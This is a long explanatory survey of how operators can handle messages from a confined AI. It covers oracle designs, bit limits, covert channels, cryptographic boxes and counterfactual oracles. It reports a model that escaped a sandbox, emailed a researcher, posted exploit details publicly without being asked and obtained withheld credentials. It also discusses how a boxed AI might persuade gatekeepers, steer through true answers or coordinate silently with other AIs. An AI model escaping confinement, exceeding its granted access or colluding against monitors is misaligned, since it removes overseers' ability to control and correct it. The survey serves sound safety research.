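# How operators should handle messages from a confined AI

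## What a confined AI is and why its messages need a procedure

A confined AI, also called a boxed AI, is one that an organisation runs on an isolated system and that can reach the outside only through channels its operators have approved. Developers use confinement when they want to study or use a system before they know whether they can trust it. The isolated system will still produce messages, and somebody has to read them and decide whether to answer or act on them. Researchers have argued about rules for handling such messages for more than a decade, mostly with hypothetical systems in mind, but in 2026 they got real cases.

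### The Mythos Preview email

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a test report published in April, describes a message from a confined AI. The company had decided not to release the model generally. In a behavioural test, an earlier version of the model was given a sandbox, a secured computer that was supposed to reach only a small number of services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge of the test. The model gained access to the wider internet and emailed the researcher, who did not expect to hear from it. It then posted details of how it had escaped on several public websites that were hard to find.

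The simulated user had asked for the escape and the email, but nobody had asked for the public posts, which Anthropic singled out as a concerning addition. The sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anthropic does not count the case as a full escape because the model did not show that it could access those weights or any internal Anthropic system. After an investigation, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that this and similar incidents were attempts to finish an assigned task by unwanted means, with no hidden goal behind them. This is a developer's judgement of its own product, though a detailed one. For the people who have to handle messages, the motive matters less than the fact that information left the sandbox by a path nobody had approved, and the news reached a researcher who was away from the test.

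The same document reports that an earlier version of the model, while preparing code-related material for an Anthropic employee, posted it publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub against the employee's intent. In several other cases, earlier versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them, including some for messaging services. A list of approved channels does little to confine an AI that can obtain credentials for others.

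### Four kinds of message

A channel is any route, approved or not, by which information enters or leaves the confined system. An operator is anyone in the organisation who runs or tests the AI or reads its output. We can use these terms to sort a confined AI's messages by who requested them, which channel they took and who received them.

A confined AI's messages are ordinarily answers to questions, and some proposals would permit nothing else. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* uses the word "oracle" for a confined AI that can only answer questions. The email to the researcher was also a requested message, because the AI had been instructed to contact that person, but it still surprised the researcher. A requested message can arrive at an unplanned time and by an unapproved route, and a procedure for the official console alone won't cover it.

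Unsolicited messages to operators are those the AI sends without being asked, or sends to someone it was not told to address. Such a message might report a fault in the test, object to the way the test is run, or make an offer. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models (2024)*, a survey of the field, gives the example of an AI that offers a guard a cure for a relative's incurable disease in exchange for its freedom. The Mythos Preview test included no such offer, and operators have no reason to expect that they can identify the kind of message from its form.

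A confined AI may also send messages through covert channels, a term from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A covert channel is a route that nobody meant to carry information. In Lampson's example, a program varies its load on a shared computer in a pattern, and another program reads the pattern from the machine's performance. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. An email sent over an internet connection that the AI was not supposed to have is unauthorised but not covert, because email is meant to carry messages. The distinction matters in practice because an operator who receives an unauthorised email at least knows that something has arrived, while a covert signal may go unnoticed.

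Some messages go to people outside the organisation, as the public posts about the exploit and the material on GitHub did. No operator reads these messages before they take effect, so rules about careful reading come too late. Operators can only find out what was sent, who received it, and who has the authority to get it taken down.

### From leaking programs to persuasive ones

Lampson wrote about confining computer programs in general, not AI. He considered a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program and wants to be certain that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. This is hard to ensure because the program could write the data into a file for its owner to collect, or hide the data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. A strict format for bills reduces the second leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" but does not eliminate it. Total isolation,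 under which the confined program calls no other program, is sufficient, but Lampson called it "quite impractical".

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers applied the problem to machine intelligence, asking whether people could develop very capable AI inside a "leakproof" simulated world, from which nothing could get out until they had judged the AI safe. He concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement is either impossible or pointless. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated Chalmers's question as a problem of computer security. He defined the AI confinement problem as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge of the confinement has authorised the exchange. Under this definition, operators can communicate with a confined AI, but someone must authorise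 every exchange.

Later writers use "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" to mean much the same thing. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The paper treats containment partly as a matter of policy on who the AI may communicate with and through what media.

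### Why a useful channel is also a risk

A completely sealed AI would need no policy for handling its messages, but it would also be useless. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines (2024)* restates Chalmers's objection in terms of classified information. It defines a contained machine as one whose workings and outputs never leak anything classified. Confining a machine completely to a virtual world amounts to classifying every fact about the real world, and a machine under that restriction cannot help with any real-world problem. Even watching such a machine without speaking to it lets some information out, because the watcher learns something and may act on it.

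Lampson's own remedy was "masking", in which the customer, not the confined program, determines what goes into each channel. This works for a bill, because the vendor can publish its prices and the customer can calculate the total. AI makes the conflict sharper because masking cannot work for an answer. An operator who could determine in advance what the AI should answer would not need to ask. That leaves the easier alternative Lampson offered to customers willing to accept some leakage, which is to limit how much a channel can carry. A choice among four fixed answers carries at most two bits, whereas a page of free text carries thousands, enough for an argument, a promise or a threat.

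The limit on information helps, but it does not directly limit harm. If an operator asks whether software is safe to install, the answer is a single bit, but a false "yes" may do as much damage as a clever essay could. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues more generally that, between parties able to reason strategically, a channel of negligible capacity may still be enough to cause a damaging outcome.

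The customer in Lampson's 1973 paper feared that data would reach a dishonest owner who was waiting for it. The reader of a confined AI's message, by contrast, is usually on the organisation's side, and the danger is what the message leads that reader to do. Security specialists use the term social engineering for getting past a safeguard by influencing the people who maintain it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy's (2017) guidelines for container software list it with information leakage and cyberattack as a threat from inside the container. Software can reduce what reaches readers, but they still have to judge whether to believe it.

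The person most exposed is the gatekeeper, who can release the AI or widen its access. According to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate took place, boxing an AI involves two challenges, which are keeping it from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing somebody to let it out. The AI-box experiment, a game in which one person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, was an early attempt to explore the second challenge. Better engineering does not remove that challenge and may make it more prominent. External testers found Mythos Preview highly capable of escaping through known flaws and misconfigurations, but in a harder test it found no new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox. That result predates the break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 and does not show what later models can do. Where the technical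 barrier holds, the obvious remaining way out is through the people with authority over it.

### The decisions a procedure has to make

Any procedure for messages has to settle who reads them, who replies, what a reply may contain, and who may act on what the AI has said. If an organisation has not settled these things in advance, whoever happens to receive a message will decide them when it arrives.

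Reading comes first because it is already a form of exposure. Babcock's slides for a talk on *The AGI Containment Problem* treat it as a question of which outputs people may see and who may see them. The strictest policy in the slides allows the AI to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. A rule about who may read messages has to cover stray messages as well as official ones. The researcher in the park could not choose whether to receive the email, but an organisation can decide beforehand whether the recipient of such a message should study it alone or pass it to someone whose job is to assess it.

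The AI learns from a reply that its message arrived, and gets some idea of the message's effect. After several replies, it may know a good deal about the person answering. Not replying avoids this, but it also rules out follow-up questions. The organisation therefore has to decide whether the reader may reply at all, or whether the reply should come from someone who was not the target of the original message.

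The content of replies is restricted because facts about the outside world may help a confined AI find weaknesses it can exploit. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* calls this risk information in-leaking. An operator's name, or a remark about which colleague can approve a request, could be such a fact. A reply may also contain a promise to the AI, and it should be clear whether the operator had the authority to make it and whether the organisation intends to keep it.

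The power to act matters most, because someone who is persuaded can do little damage without it. Releasing the AI is the extreme case, but operators more often face smaller decisions, such as whether to run a program the AI has written or grant it one more permission. Each of these steps can widen the AI's access without anyone having decided to release it. Operators may take them even when the AI has not tried to persuade them. Anthropic observes that more capable models can be used productively with greater autonomy, and that this gives users a natural incentive to watch them less closely. A rule that only a named gatekeeper may widen access therefore helps protect against operators widening it for convenience, as well as against persuasion by the AI.

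### The main views

The oldest kind of proposal would let the AI answer only by choosing from a short list fixed beforehand, so that it has no room to make a case. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes multiple-choice output as effective but acknowledges that it makes the AI less useful.

Another approach tries to remove the AI's reason to persuade. Its best-known design is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers.

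Supporters of conversation under separated roles accept that operators will need to talk to the AI at length, and they divide the work so that the people who read and reply to its messages cannot release it or carry out its requests.

Others argue that operators should reply in good faith, telling the AI the truth and keeping their promises to it. One reason is moral, because the AI may have experiences or interests that matter. Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether its own models do. Another reason is practical, because an AI that can expect an honest hearing has less reason to go around its operators.

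Some researchers think that no procedure will hold against a sufficiently capable system. In *On Controllability of AI (2020)*, Yampolskiy cites an apparent "general consensus" among researchers that confinement cannot be maintained. He also discusses a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and no algorithm can do that. The consensus is a report of opinion, and the proof, as Yampolskiy acknowledges, covers only arbitrary programs, so it does not show that operators must fail with one particular system over a limited period. Yampolskiy thinks secure long-term confinement is unlikely, but he proposed a protocol anyway, hoping to give researchers "a little more time"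 to find a permanent solution.

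## The case for allowing only minimal answers

The strictest view assumes that a confined AI could be much better at persuasion than the people who read its output. Choosing those people well or training them would then not protect them, and the remaining safeguard would be to leave the AI no room to persuade. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, quote Armstrong, Bostrom and Sandberg's warning that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world". It could offer an unselfish operator an end to hunger and disease, and a selfish one whatever that person wants, so good character is no defence. People who accept this premise conclude that operators should never converse with a strong confined AI, and should accept only outputs that are too small to hold an argument or so rigid that a machine can check them before anybody looks.

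### Safe questions

Yampolskiy's protocol lets the AI answer only safe questions. He defines a safe question as one that a human could answer without help from a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test without the AI, and the scientist thinks they are about equally likely to be the right one. The scientist asks the AI which to try first.

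The scientist could have picked either answer without the AI, so the AI can change only how soon the cure arrives. The answer is a single bit, which leaves very little room for a hidden message. The possible damage is also easy to work out. If exactly one candidate works, a scientist who tosses a coin gets the cure after either three or six years, or four and a half on average. An honest AI that knows the answer brings this down to three years, and a dishonest one raises it to six. Yampolskiy likens the AI to a very lucky guesser in a multiple-choice test. The design is safe because the AI can do no worse than an unlucky guesser.

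Before a question goes to the AI, a group of experts checks that it meets the definition. The protocol also shuffles the possible answers so that the AI can't signal by position, for instance by always picking the first option. Shuffling does not bring the channel below one bit, however, because the AI has to read the options to choose sensibly between them, and so it can also choose by content.

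Yampolskiy believed that the protocol would be secure against leaks even if the AI had a full description of it. That is a sensible standard, since a capable AI may well guess the rules.

The protocol also grades communication by level. According to the summary in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, operators start at the strictest level. To allow more, they reset the AI and step down one level, repeating this until they reach the level they want. The reset prevents the AI from carrying over what it learned about its readers under the stricter rules.

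A weakness of the levels is that people decide when to move to a less strict one, and a run of good answers is their natural reason to do so. A determined AI might get people to relax the constraints little by little without ever arguing for it. A reset erases the AI's memory but not its goals, so an AI that wants more freedom can work out again that good answers are the way to get it.

### Counting the bits

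With *k* yes/no answers the AI can send at most *k* bits, because there are only 2^*k* different sequences of answers. A persuasive letter of 300 English words has about 1,800 characters including spaces. It holds about 1,800 bits at very roughly one bit per character, a rate that allows for how predictable English spelling is. An AI that gives 20 yes/no answers a day would need about 90 days to send the letter, though this time depends heavily on the answer format.

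| Permitted answer | Bits per answer | Answers needed for 1,800 bits | Days at 20 answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1,800 | 90 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | about 1.6 | about 1,140 | 57 |
| A probability with about 1,000 possible values | about 10 | about 180 | 9 |

The formats in the lower two rows come from *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which recommends the three-way answer to slow down social engineering. It warns that giving a probability to three significant figures raises the risk, but adds that richer answers may save some follow-up questions.

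The 90-day estimate is a best case for the AI. It assumes perfect compression, a reader who knows how to undo it, and an AI that uses every answer for the hidden letter without having any of them checked. If the AI spelled the letter out at five bits per character, it would need 9,000 answers and about 450 days, and somebody would still have to realise that the answers spelled anything. At these rates, operators have little reason to fear that the AI will smuggle out a message of this length.

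The same arithmetic is less reassuring when operators act on the answers. Thirty yes/no answers, which take a day and a half at the same pace, can form 1,073,741,824 different sequences. If each answer settles a decision, the AI has chosen one of about a billion courses of action, and it needs no argument to do so because the operators already follow its advice.

Operators can also undo the limit themselves. Anyone who wants a computer program from a yes/no oracle can ask whether the program's first bit is a 1, then ask the same about each bit after it until the program is complete. No single question looks dangerous, so a bit limit has to cover all questions from all staff over the whole life of the system. It also has to stop people from assembling the answers into something they could not have approved as one message.

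Counting the bits in an AI's answers does not measure what it learns from the questions. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an AI could deduce huge amounts from any question it receives, and operators have no way to calculate how much they have revealed. A question about two cancer drugs, for example, reveals what the organisation works on and how far it has got. Even an AI limited to a one-bit answer can use that knowledge to choose its answer.

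### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) formalized the idea of small answers. They deliberately assume a worst case in which the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, earns the highest possible reward by escaping, and can produce at least one output that would eventually get it released. An AI free to choose any output would choose such an output. Their low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list *L* of permitted answers that people have screened for outputs that could lead to escape. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only messages shorter than *K*.

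The list also serves as part of the question, and the reward supplies the rest. Suppose *L* is a list of companies and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. With ten companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer, about 0.56 for the fifth and 0 for the last. After the week is over the operators pay the reward, and the episode ends.

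The reward has to be episodic, meaning that the AI acts only to earn the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits and have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Unless they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, even if each half is safe on its own.

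Two parts of this design are hard to rely on. One is *K*, because nobody knows how short a dangerous message can be. A participant in an online discussion of encrypted confinement expected that 256 bits would already be too many if people outside studied them closely. At 20 yes/no answers a day, an AI would send that much in 13 days. The figure is a guess, and it seems hard to replace with a measurement, since the danger of a message depends on who reads it and what they already want.

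Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument also relies on the episodic reward to produce an AI that does not care about anything after the current question. That is an assumption about the AI's motives, even though minimal answers were attractive because operators would not need to know what the AI wants. If training produces an AI with longer-term aims, each answer is still restricted, but operators lose the protection against a series of answers.

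### Resets and rationed use

Resetting the AI to a saved state after every answer is a cruder way to get a similar effect, because the AI then has no memory of earlier questions. Sarma and Hay list this among the proposed controls because it would prevent a campaign of social engineering across many answers. An AI that wanted to send the 300-word letter would not know which bits it had already sent.

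Restoring a fresh copy for each question works only to the extent that the questions reveal nothing about what came before. A copy can learn its place in the series from a question that mentions yesterday's result, or even today's date. Copies restored from the same state also reason in the same way, so each may be able to predict what the others will do.

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, would limit the number of uses. He calls each use of a general AI a tick and assumes that every tick carries some small chance of catastrophe that nobody can bring down to zero. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the operators use the AI 1,000 times, the probability of no catastrophe is

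(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90 per cent. After 10,000 uses it would be about 37 per cent. Turchin points out that hard scientific problems may need only a limited number of answers, far fewer than the billions of correct decisions a self-driving car has to make. On this reasoning moderate safety may be enough for a system that its operators rarely use.

The calculation is correct, but the operators have no way to learn the risk per use, which it depends on. To be 95 per cent confident that this risk is below 1 in 10,000, they would need roughly 30,000 trial runs without a failure, thirty times the number of uses they meant to allow. The formula also assumes that the risk is the same at every use, which would be false for an AI that waits to lie until a question is important enough.

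Turchin's ration also differs from a limit on bits. To save ticks, he suggests asking the oracle once for the code of a narrow AI that searches for life-extending drugs. This counts as a single use, but a program holds far more information than a thousand yes/no answers, and people would run it. An organisation that counts only questions will be tempted to ask for large answers, so it needs to count the size of the answers too.

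Turchin thinks that a combination of many imperfect barriers like these may contain an AI of about human level, but that an AI far above that level would be unsafe to run even once, whatever question it was asked.

### Output that only a machine reads

A different kind of proposal lets the AI write as much as it likes but keeps people from reading it. In a thought experiment called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, operators choose a mathematical statement in advance and ask the AI to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. The operators then destroy the proof unread.

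This is stronger than a yes/no question because the AI cannot falsely claim success. A 1 means that a valid proof exists, regardless of the AI's goals, while a 0 is less informative because the AI may have failed or chosen not to try.

Interactive proofs, a technique from theoretical computer science, extend the idea to claims whose full proof would be too long to check. A weak but trustworthy program, the verifier, tests a powerful but untrusted one, the prover, with random challenges. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles the labels on its points and asks the prover which network it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy contains no clue, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A false claim has about a one in a million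 chance of surviving 20 rounds. The prover sends 20 bits in total, all to the verifier, and the operators see only whether the verifier accepted the claim.

An operator who wants the proof itself has to recover it through many yes-or-no answers. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) describes a filter that stands between a hostile AI and its operators. A valid proof of a famous theorem might still contain a hidden threat, so the filter never shows the proof and reports only whether the AI found one. It accepts messages for, say, ten minutes and always reports at exactly ten minutes, so that the timing carries no information. The operators put their questions to a succession of AIs, rewarding each one that succeeds and destroying each one that fails. They ask for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until an AI finds one. They then ask whether there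 is a proof of that length that begins with 0, and work out the remaining bits one at a time in the same way.

At the end, the operators hold the alphabetically first of the shortest possible proofs, and the AI has had no influence over which proof they got. The simple version takes about two questions per bit. Christiano estimated that a version that halves the search range each time would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long, though its last step lets one whole message through.

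The scheme fails, as Christiano later acknowledged in a note added to the post. It assumes that each AI will give a proof whenever it can, because it cares more about its own reward than about anything that happens later. Commenters objected that the AIs might coordinate without communicating. Each could withhold harmless proofs and accept destruction, so that the operators would eventually receive a proof containing a harmful message. The AIs can only choose whether to stay silent, but those choices together still determine which proof the operators receive.

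Christiano had proposed a more elaborate barrier earlier that year. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to run a program on encrypted data without being able to read the data or the result. The operators encrypt the AI and run it on a machine that does not hold the secret key, so its output is encrypted too. Once the AI has finished, they destroy it and run an automatic test on the still-encrypted output to check whether it is what they asked for. They decrypt one bit, which shows whether the output passed, and use the output only if it did.

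If the cryptographic assumptions hold, this also protects against covert channels that involve the AI's computation, because an AI that could make its hardware behave in a detectably different way would have broken the encryption. Christiano acknowledged that the secret key might leak as radiation from the machine that uses it, and he said the encryption schemes of the time were very inefficient. He thought the weak point was the test, not the quarantine. In his main example, the output is another AI, and the test has to establish that the new AI is safe. One commenter thought people were very unlikely to learn to verify a finished AI from a hostile source before they could build a safe one themselves.

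Researchers have pursued less ambitious versions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes work by Trask on training neural networks under this kind of encryption, so that a person with the key decides when to decrypt a prediction. The December 2023 post *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* reports four months of study towards building such a box. Encryption lets the operators control whether and when they read something, but it doesn't change the text they decrypt, so they still need a rule about how much to decrypt.

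Mathematics suits all these designs because a machine can check the result. Sarma and Hay recommend starting with computer algebra systems, which solve equations and manipulate formulas, as simple oracles for one field. They want developers to combine these systems with theorem provers, which verify every step. They also warn that a larger AI could exploit flaws in such a component to give its users answers that are hard to verify.

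Critics usually complain that the provability oracle is safe but nearly useless, because researchers seldom know exactly which theorem they need, and most of the work is finding the right statement to prove. If the AI may also suggest statements, it can again send operators much more information and influence what people build.

### No messages to people at all

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) removes human readers. The protocol places several very different superintelligences in separate boxes, where they cannot communicate with people or directly with each other. Each can use a shared interface to submit a proof that it is aligned, meaning that its goals fit human ones, to judge the others' proofs, to ask to modify itself, and to report hidden messages in the others' submissions. The system terminates any AI that the others decide has hidden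 a message.

An AI gains reputation when it judges correctly and loses it when it doesn't. The largest group of AIs that tend to agree with one another decides what counts as correct. Negozio compares this to a professor who asks students separately which tyre went flat on the way to a missed exam, because truthful students will agree and liars probably will not. An AI leaves its box when it has a high reputation and several other AIs with high reputations have verified its proof.

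Negozio gives several reasons for not involving people in checking the proofs. People may not be able to understand the proofs, they would slow the process down, and a superintelligence might trick them into accepting a false proof. Every proof that people read would also give the AIs some influence on the outside world.

The protocol is more vulnerable to matching lies than the tyre question is. A car has four tyres, so two students who guess separately agree one time in four, but a judgement of "valid" or "invalid" has only one wrong answer, so AIs that lie will all tell the same lie. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests a similar check, in which operators put one question to several isolated oracles and look for disagreement. That check has the same weakness if the answers are yes or no, so minimal answers make cross-checks less effective. Negozio assumes that the AIs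 want to be released, and each could decide, without any communication, to approve every proof. The protocol requires a demonstrated flaw for a rejection but nothing comparable for an approval.

The design assumes that somebody already knows how to build superintelligences that differ enough from one another and how to box them securely. It also ends with the release of an AI, which is the largest output a confined system could have. Operators who would not trust themselves to read a page from the AI would be relying on the other superintelligences to decide whether to release it.

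### Can a safe question be worth asking?

A one-bit answer is valuable when the decision it settles would otherwise take a lot of time or money. Yampolskiy's cancer question is an example, since a good answer saves a year and a half on average. This also makes a false answer hard to catch, because the scientist learns the truth only after the three years that the question was meant to save. Questions whose answers people can check in an afternoon are safer, but there is less reason to ask them.

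The two options are equally likely only as far as the experts know. Suppose one of the drugs has a delayed and disastrous side effect that no trial would reveal. A scientist who tosses a coin has an even chance of avoiding that drug, whereas a hostile AI that knows about the side effect will pick it every time. Expert review does not help, because the reviewers don't know about the side effect either. The AI is still comparable to an unlucky guesser for one question, but not over 30, because a guesser would produce a particular harmful sequence about once in a billion attempts and the AI can produce it at will.

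In the online discussion *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one participant argued that no question to a powerful oracle is safe until people have verified how it interprets grammar. This objection is weakest when the oracle is given a formal statement or a fixed list of answers, as the minimal view requires.

Defenders can reply that operators would have taken one of the two options anyway, and that they can verify some answers after the fact. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given time, and then checking a random sample of the answers. The operators must choose the sample after the AI has answered, since an AI that can tell which questions are tests may answer those differently. If they check a thousand answers and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the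 answers are false. This is good evidence that the AI does not lie often, but a random sample of 1,000 answers has only a one in ten chance of including a single lie among 10,000.

### Steering with true answers

An AI can influence its readers without lying. The "undetermined" option lets it withhold a true answer when it chooses. Many questions, such as which of two research projects deserves funding, also have no true answer when the operators ask them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concedes that a narrow channel does not stop an oracle from pushing human development in a particular direction through the content of its answers.

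Predictions can also make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that names a share, after which investors buy it and the price goes up. The oracle has answered correctly, and it has also caused the result. They call a question top answer preserving if the answer that would have been best had the oracle stayed silent is still the best one after it has answered. In their notation, with ∅ for a blank answer, the condition is

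arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′)),

where both sides range over the permitted answers o′. The worst questions are those where the oracle can turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one just by naming it. Operators can try to avoid such questions, but to recognise them they must predict how people will react to each possible answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to avoid this problem.

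One proposal for questions without a checkable answer is that the operators fund both the project the oracle recommends and another drawn at random from the same list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. This gives the operators some evidence about whether the advice is good, but it does not show what a long series of good recommendations is leading to.

Operators can make steering harder by fixing all their questions in advance, so that no answer affects what they ask next. They can also ask unrelated questions, because 30 answers on unrelated subjects are much harder to combine into a plan than 30 steps of one project. Both measures make the AI much less useful, since researchers usually choose each question based on the last answer.

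The more careful defenders claim only a limited benefit. Armstrong and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems*, say that oracles are not particularly safe, because people can still fall for traps and social engineering and may come to depend on the answers. They still regard an oracle as strictly safer than an AI that acts in the world. If the aim is only to buy time, an imperfect bit limit is enough, provided it slows the AI more than it slows the people looking for a better solution.

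Organisations may not accept the drawbacks of minimal answers. Turchin expects the expense and complexity of confinement to limit the AI's usefulness, and he notes that some developers could refuse to confine their systems at all. Allowing only minimal answers also rules out most of what developers now want from a confined model. Anthropic could not have run its sandbox test of Mythos Preview with a list of permitted answers, because the test was meant to find out what the model would do when free to write and run code.

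## The case for removing the AI's reason to persuade

An operator who needs more than a few bits from a confined AI has to read text that the AI was free to compose. Some researchers would make this safer by ensuring that influencing a reader never raises the AI's reward. The AI would then have no reason to try, and safety would depend less on the reader's ability to resist. Two designs, the counterfactual oracle and Boxed Myopic AI, come with a formal argument that the AI lacks this incentive.

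### The counterfactual oracle

Operators could remove the motive by always switching the oracle off before anybody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that such an oracle would be useless, because it would have no reason to give a correct answer either. Their counterfactual oracle has a reason to be correct but none to persuade. A random draw decides what happens to each answer. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read what it wrote. Occasionally nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the true value is known, and pays a reward according to how close the answer was. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this rare case an erasure and write the reward as

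R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, F is the quantity the operators asked about, o is the oracle's answer and S is the score. The score has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle does best on average by stating the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule.

The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its expected score when one happens. That probability is constant, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. Nobody reads the answer o in an erasure, so o cannot change F. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given that the answer stays unread.

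Suppose the operators ask the AI to forecast what a share's price will be in three months, and they hide 1 per cent of the answers. If nobody reads the answer, the price is equally likely to be 90 or 110. A forecast of 100 would not affect the price, but a forecast of 40 would start a panic and drive it to exactly 40.

| Answer | Expected score if people read it | Expected score if nobody reads it | Expected reward with 1% hidden |
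|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | −100 | −1 |
| 40 | 0 | −3,700 | −37 |

An ordinary oracle is scored on answers that people read, so it would forecast 40 and be exactly right. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from the panic, so it forecasts 100. The same reasoning applies to a message that persuades the reader to release the AI. The oracle scores zero if somebody reads the message, and terribly if only the automatic system does.

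The argument requires that the oracle can neither influence the draw nor predict it. With negative squared error, the oracle never scores above zero, so it would do best if erasures never happened. Armstrong's slides *AI safety* use the equivalent reward (2MU − M²) × I_E, where M is the answer and U the quantity. This version gives a high reward for good answers, so the oracle would do best if every answer were erased. If the oracle could predict the draw, it would have no reason to care what it wrote when it expected its answer to be read.

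### Which questions it can answer

The counterfactual oracle may write at any length, which is its main advantage over the low-bandwidth oracle. It can also answer many questions at once, in which case a single draw covers all of them and the reward is the sum of the scores.

The automatic system must be able to mark the answers without the oracle's help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, in an erasure, the operators test the treatment and the system records the result. An organisation that hides 1 per cent of the oracle's answers must be ready to run that trial 1 per cent of the time, without having seen the answer.

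Operators can also ask what would happen if they took some step X. In his slides, Armstrong multiplies the reward by a second indicator, which is 1 only if X happens, so the best answer becomes E(U | E, X). When X is rare, the answer seldom affects the oracle's reward. If erasures make up 1 per cent of cases and the operators would fund a project in one erasure out of 1,000, the oracle's answer about that project affects its reward once in 100,000 cases.

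The answers also describe what would happen if nobody read them, which may differ from what happens once the operators do. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned to predict the unread case almost perfectly, but its error in the read case never went to zero. If a company would have made 6 without any forecast, a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. An oracle trained on answers that people had read would instead have moved towards 10.5, the only forecast that would still be correct after people read it.

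The network learned only from questions whose answers were hidden. If operators hide 1 per cent of answers, one question at a time, they need to ask about 50,000 questions to give the oracle 500 training examples.

Longer answers need a more sophisticated scoring program. In a 2019 post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to put to such oracles. One entrant suggested asking an oracle to predict the best posts on a research forum in some future period, with a machine-learning model scoring the predictions by their similarity to the real posts. The entrant acknowledged that the oracle might write text that attacks the scoring model, in which case the operators would need a simpler measure. The oracle would gain directly from fooling a program that judges prose, and such a program is easier to fool than one that only subtracts one number from another.

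Giammona proposed asking for a proof of an important theorem in a format that proof-checking software can read. A program grades the proofs, as with the provability oracle, but people read all of them except those kept hidden from them. Every valid proof earns the same reward, so the oracle has no reason to choose or avoid one that contains a hidden message. A numerical forecast under a proper scoring rule does not have this problem, because only one answer is best.

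### When other AIs affect the answer

After an erasure, the operators still lack the answer they wanted, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid them from putting the question to a second oracle. The first oracle could foresee that people would read the second one's answer, so its own best answer would describe a world that an oracle had influenced.

Another contest entry builds in this dependence. In an erasure, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the system rewards the oracle for having predicted that person's answer. A commenter worried that the oracle might slant its help to make the main answer easier to predict. The reply was that the system rewards the oracle for each answer only on that answer's own question, so the oracle gains nothing by slanting it. This holds only if the reward is episodic, which the low-bandwidth oracle also requires. Otherwise,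 the oracle can again use its help as a means of influence.

A hostile AI can also reach the operators through an honest oracle. One entrant suggested asking the oracle to predict the most useful message the operators would write to themselves a week later if they never saw its answer. Suppose that, in the world where they don't see the answer, a hostile AI takes over their computers within the week and writes the message itself. The correct prediction is then the hostile AI's message, and the oracle delivers it without any motive of its own. If each week's message could include the next oracle's prediction, a chain of oracles could carry text back from much further in the future. Another commenter noted that this attack is limited because the hostile AI would have to spend effort on a message that can affect only a world other than its own.

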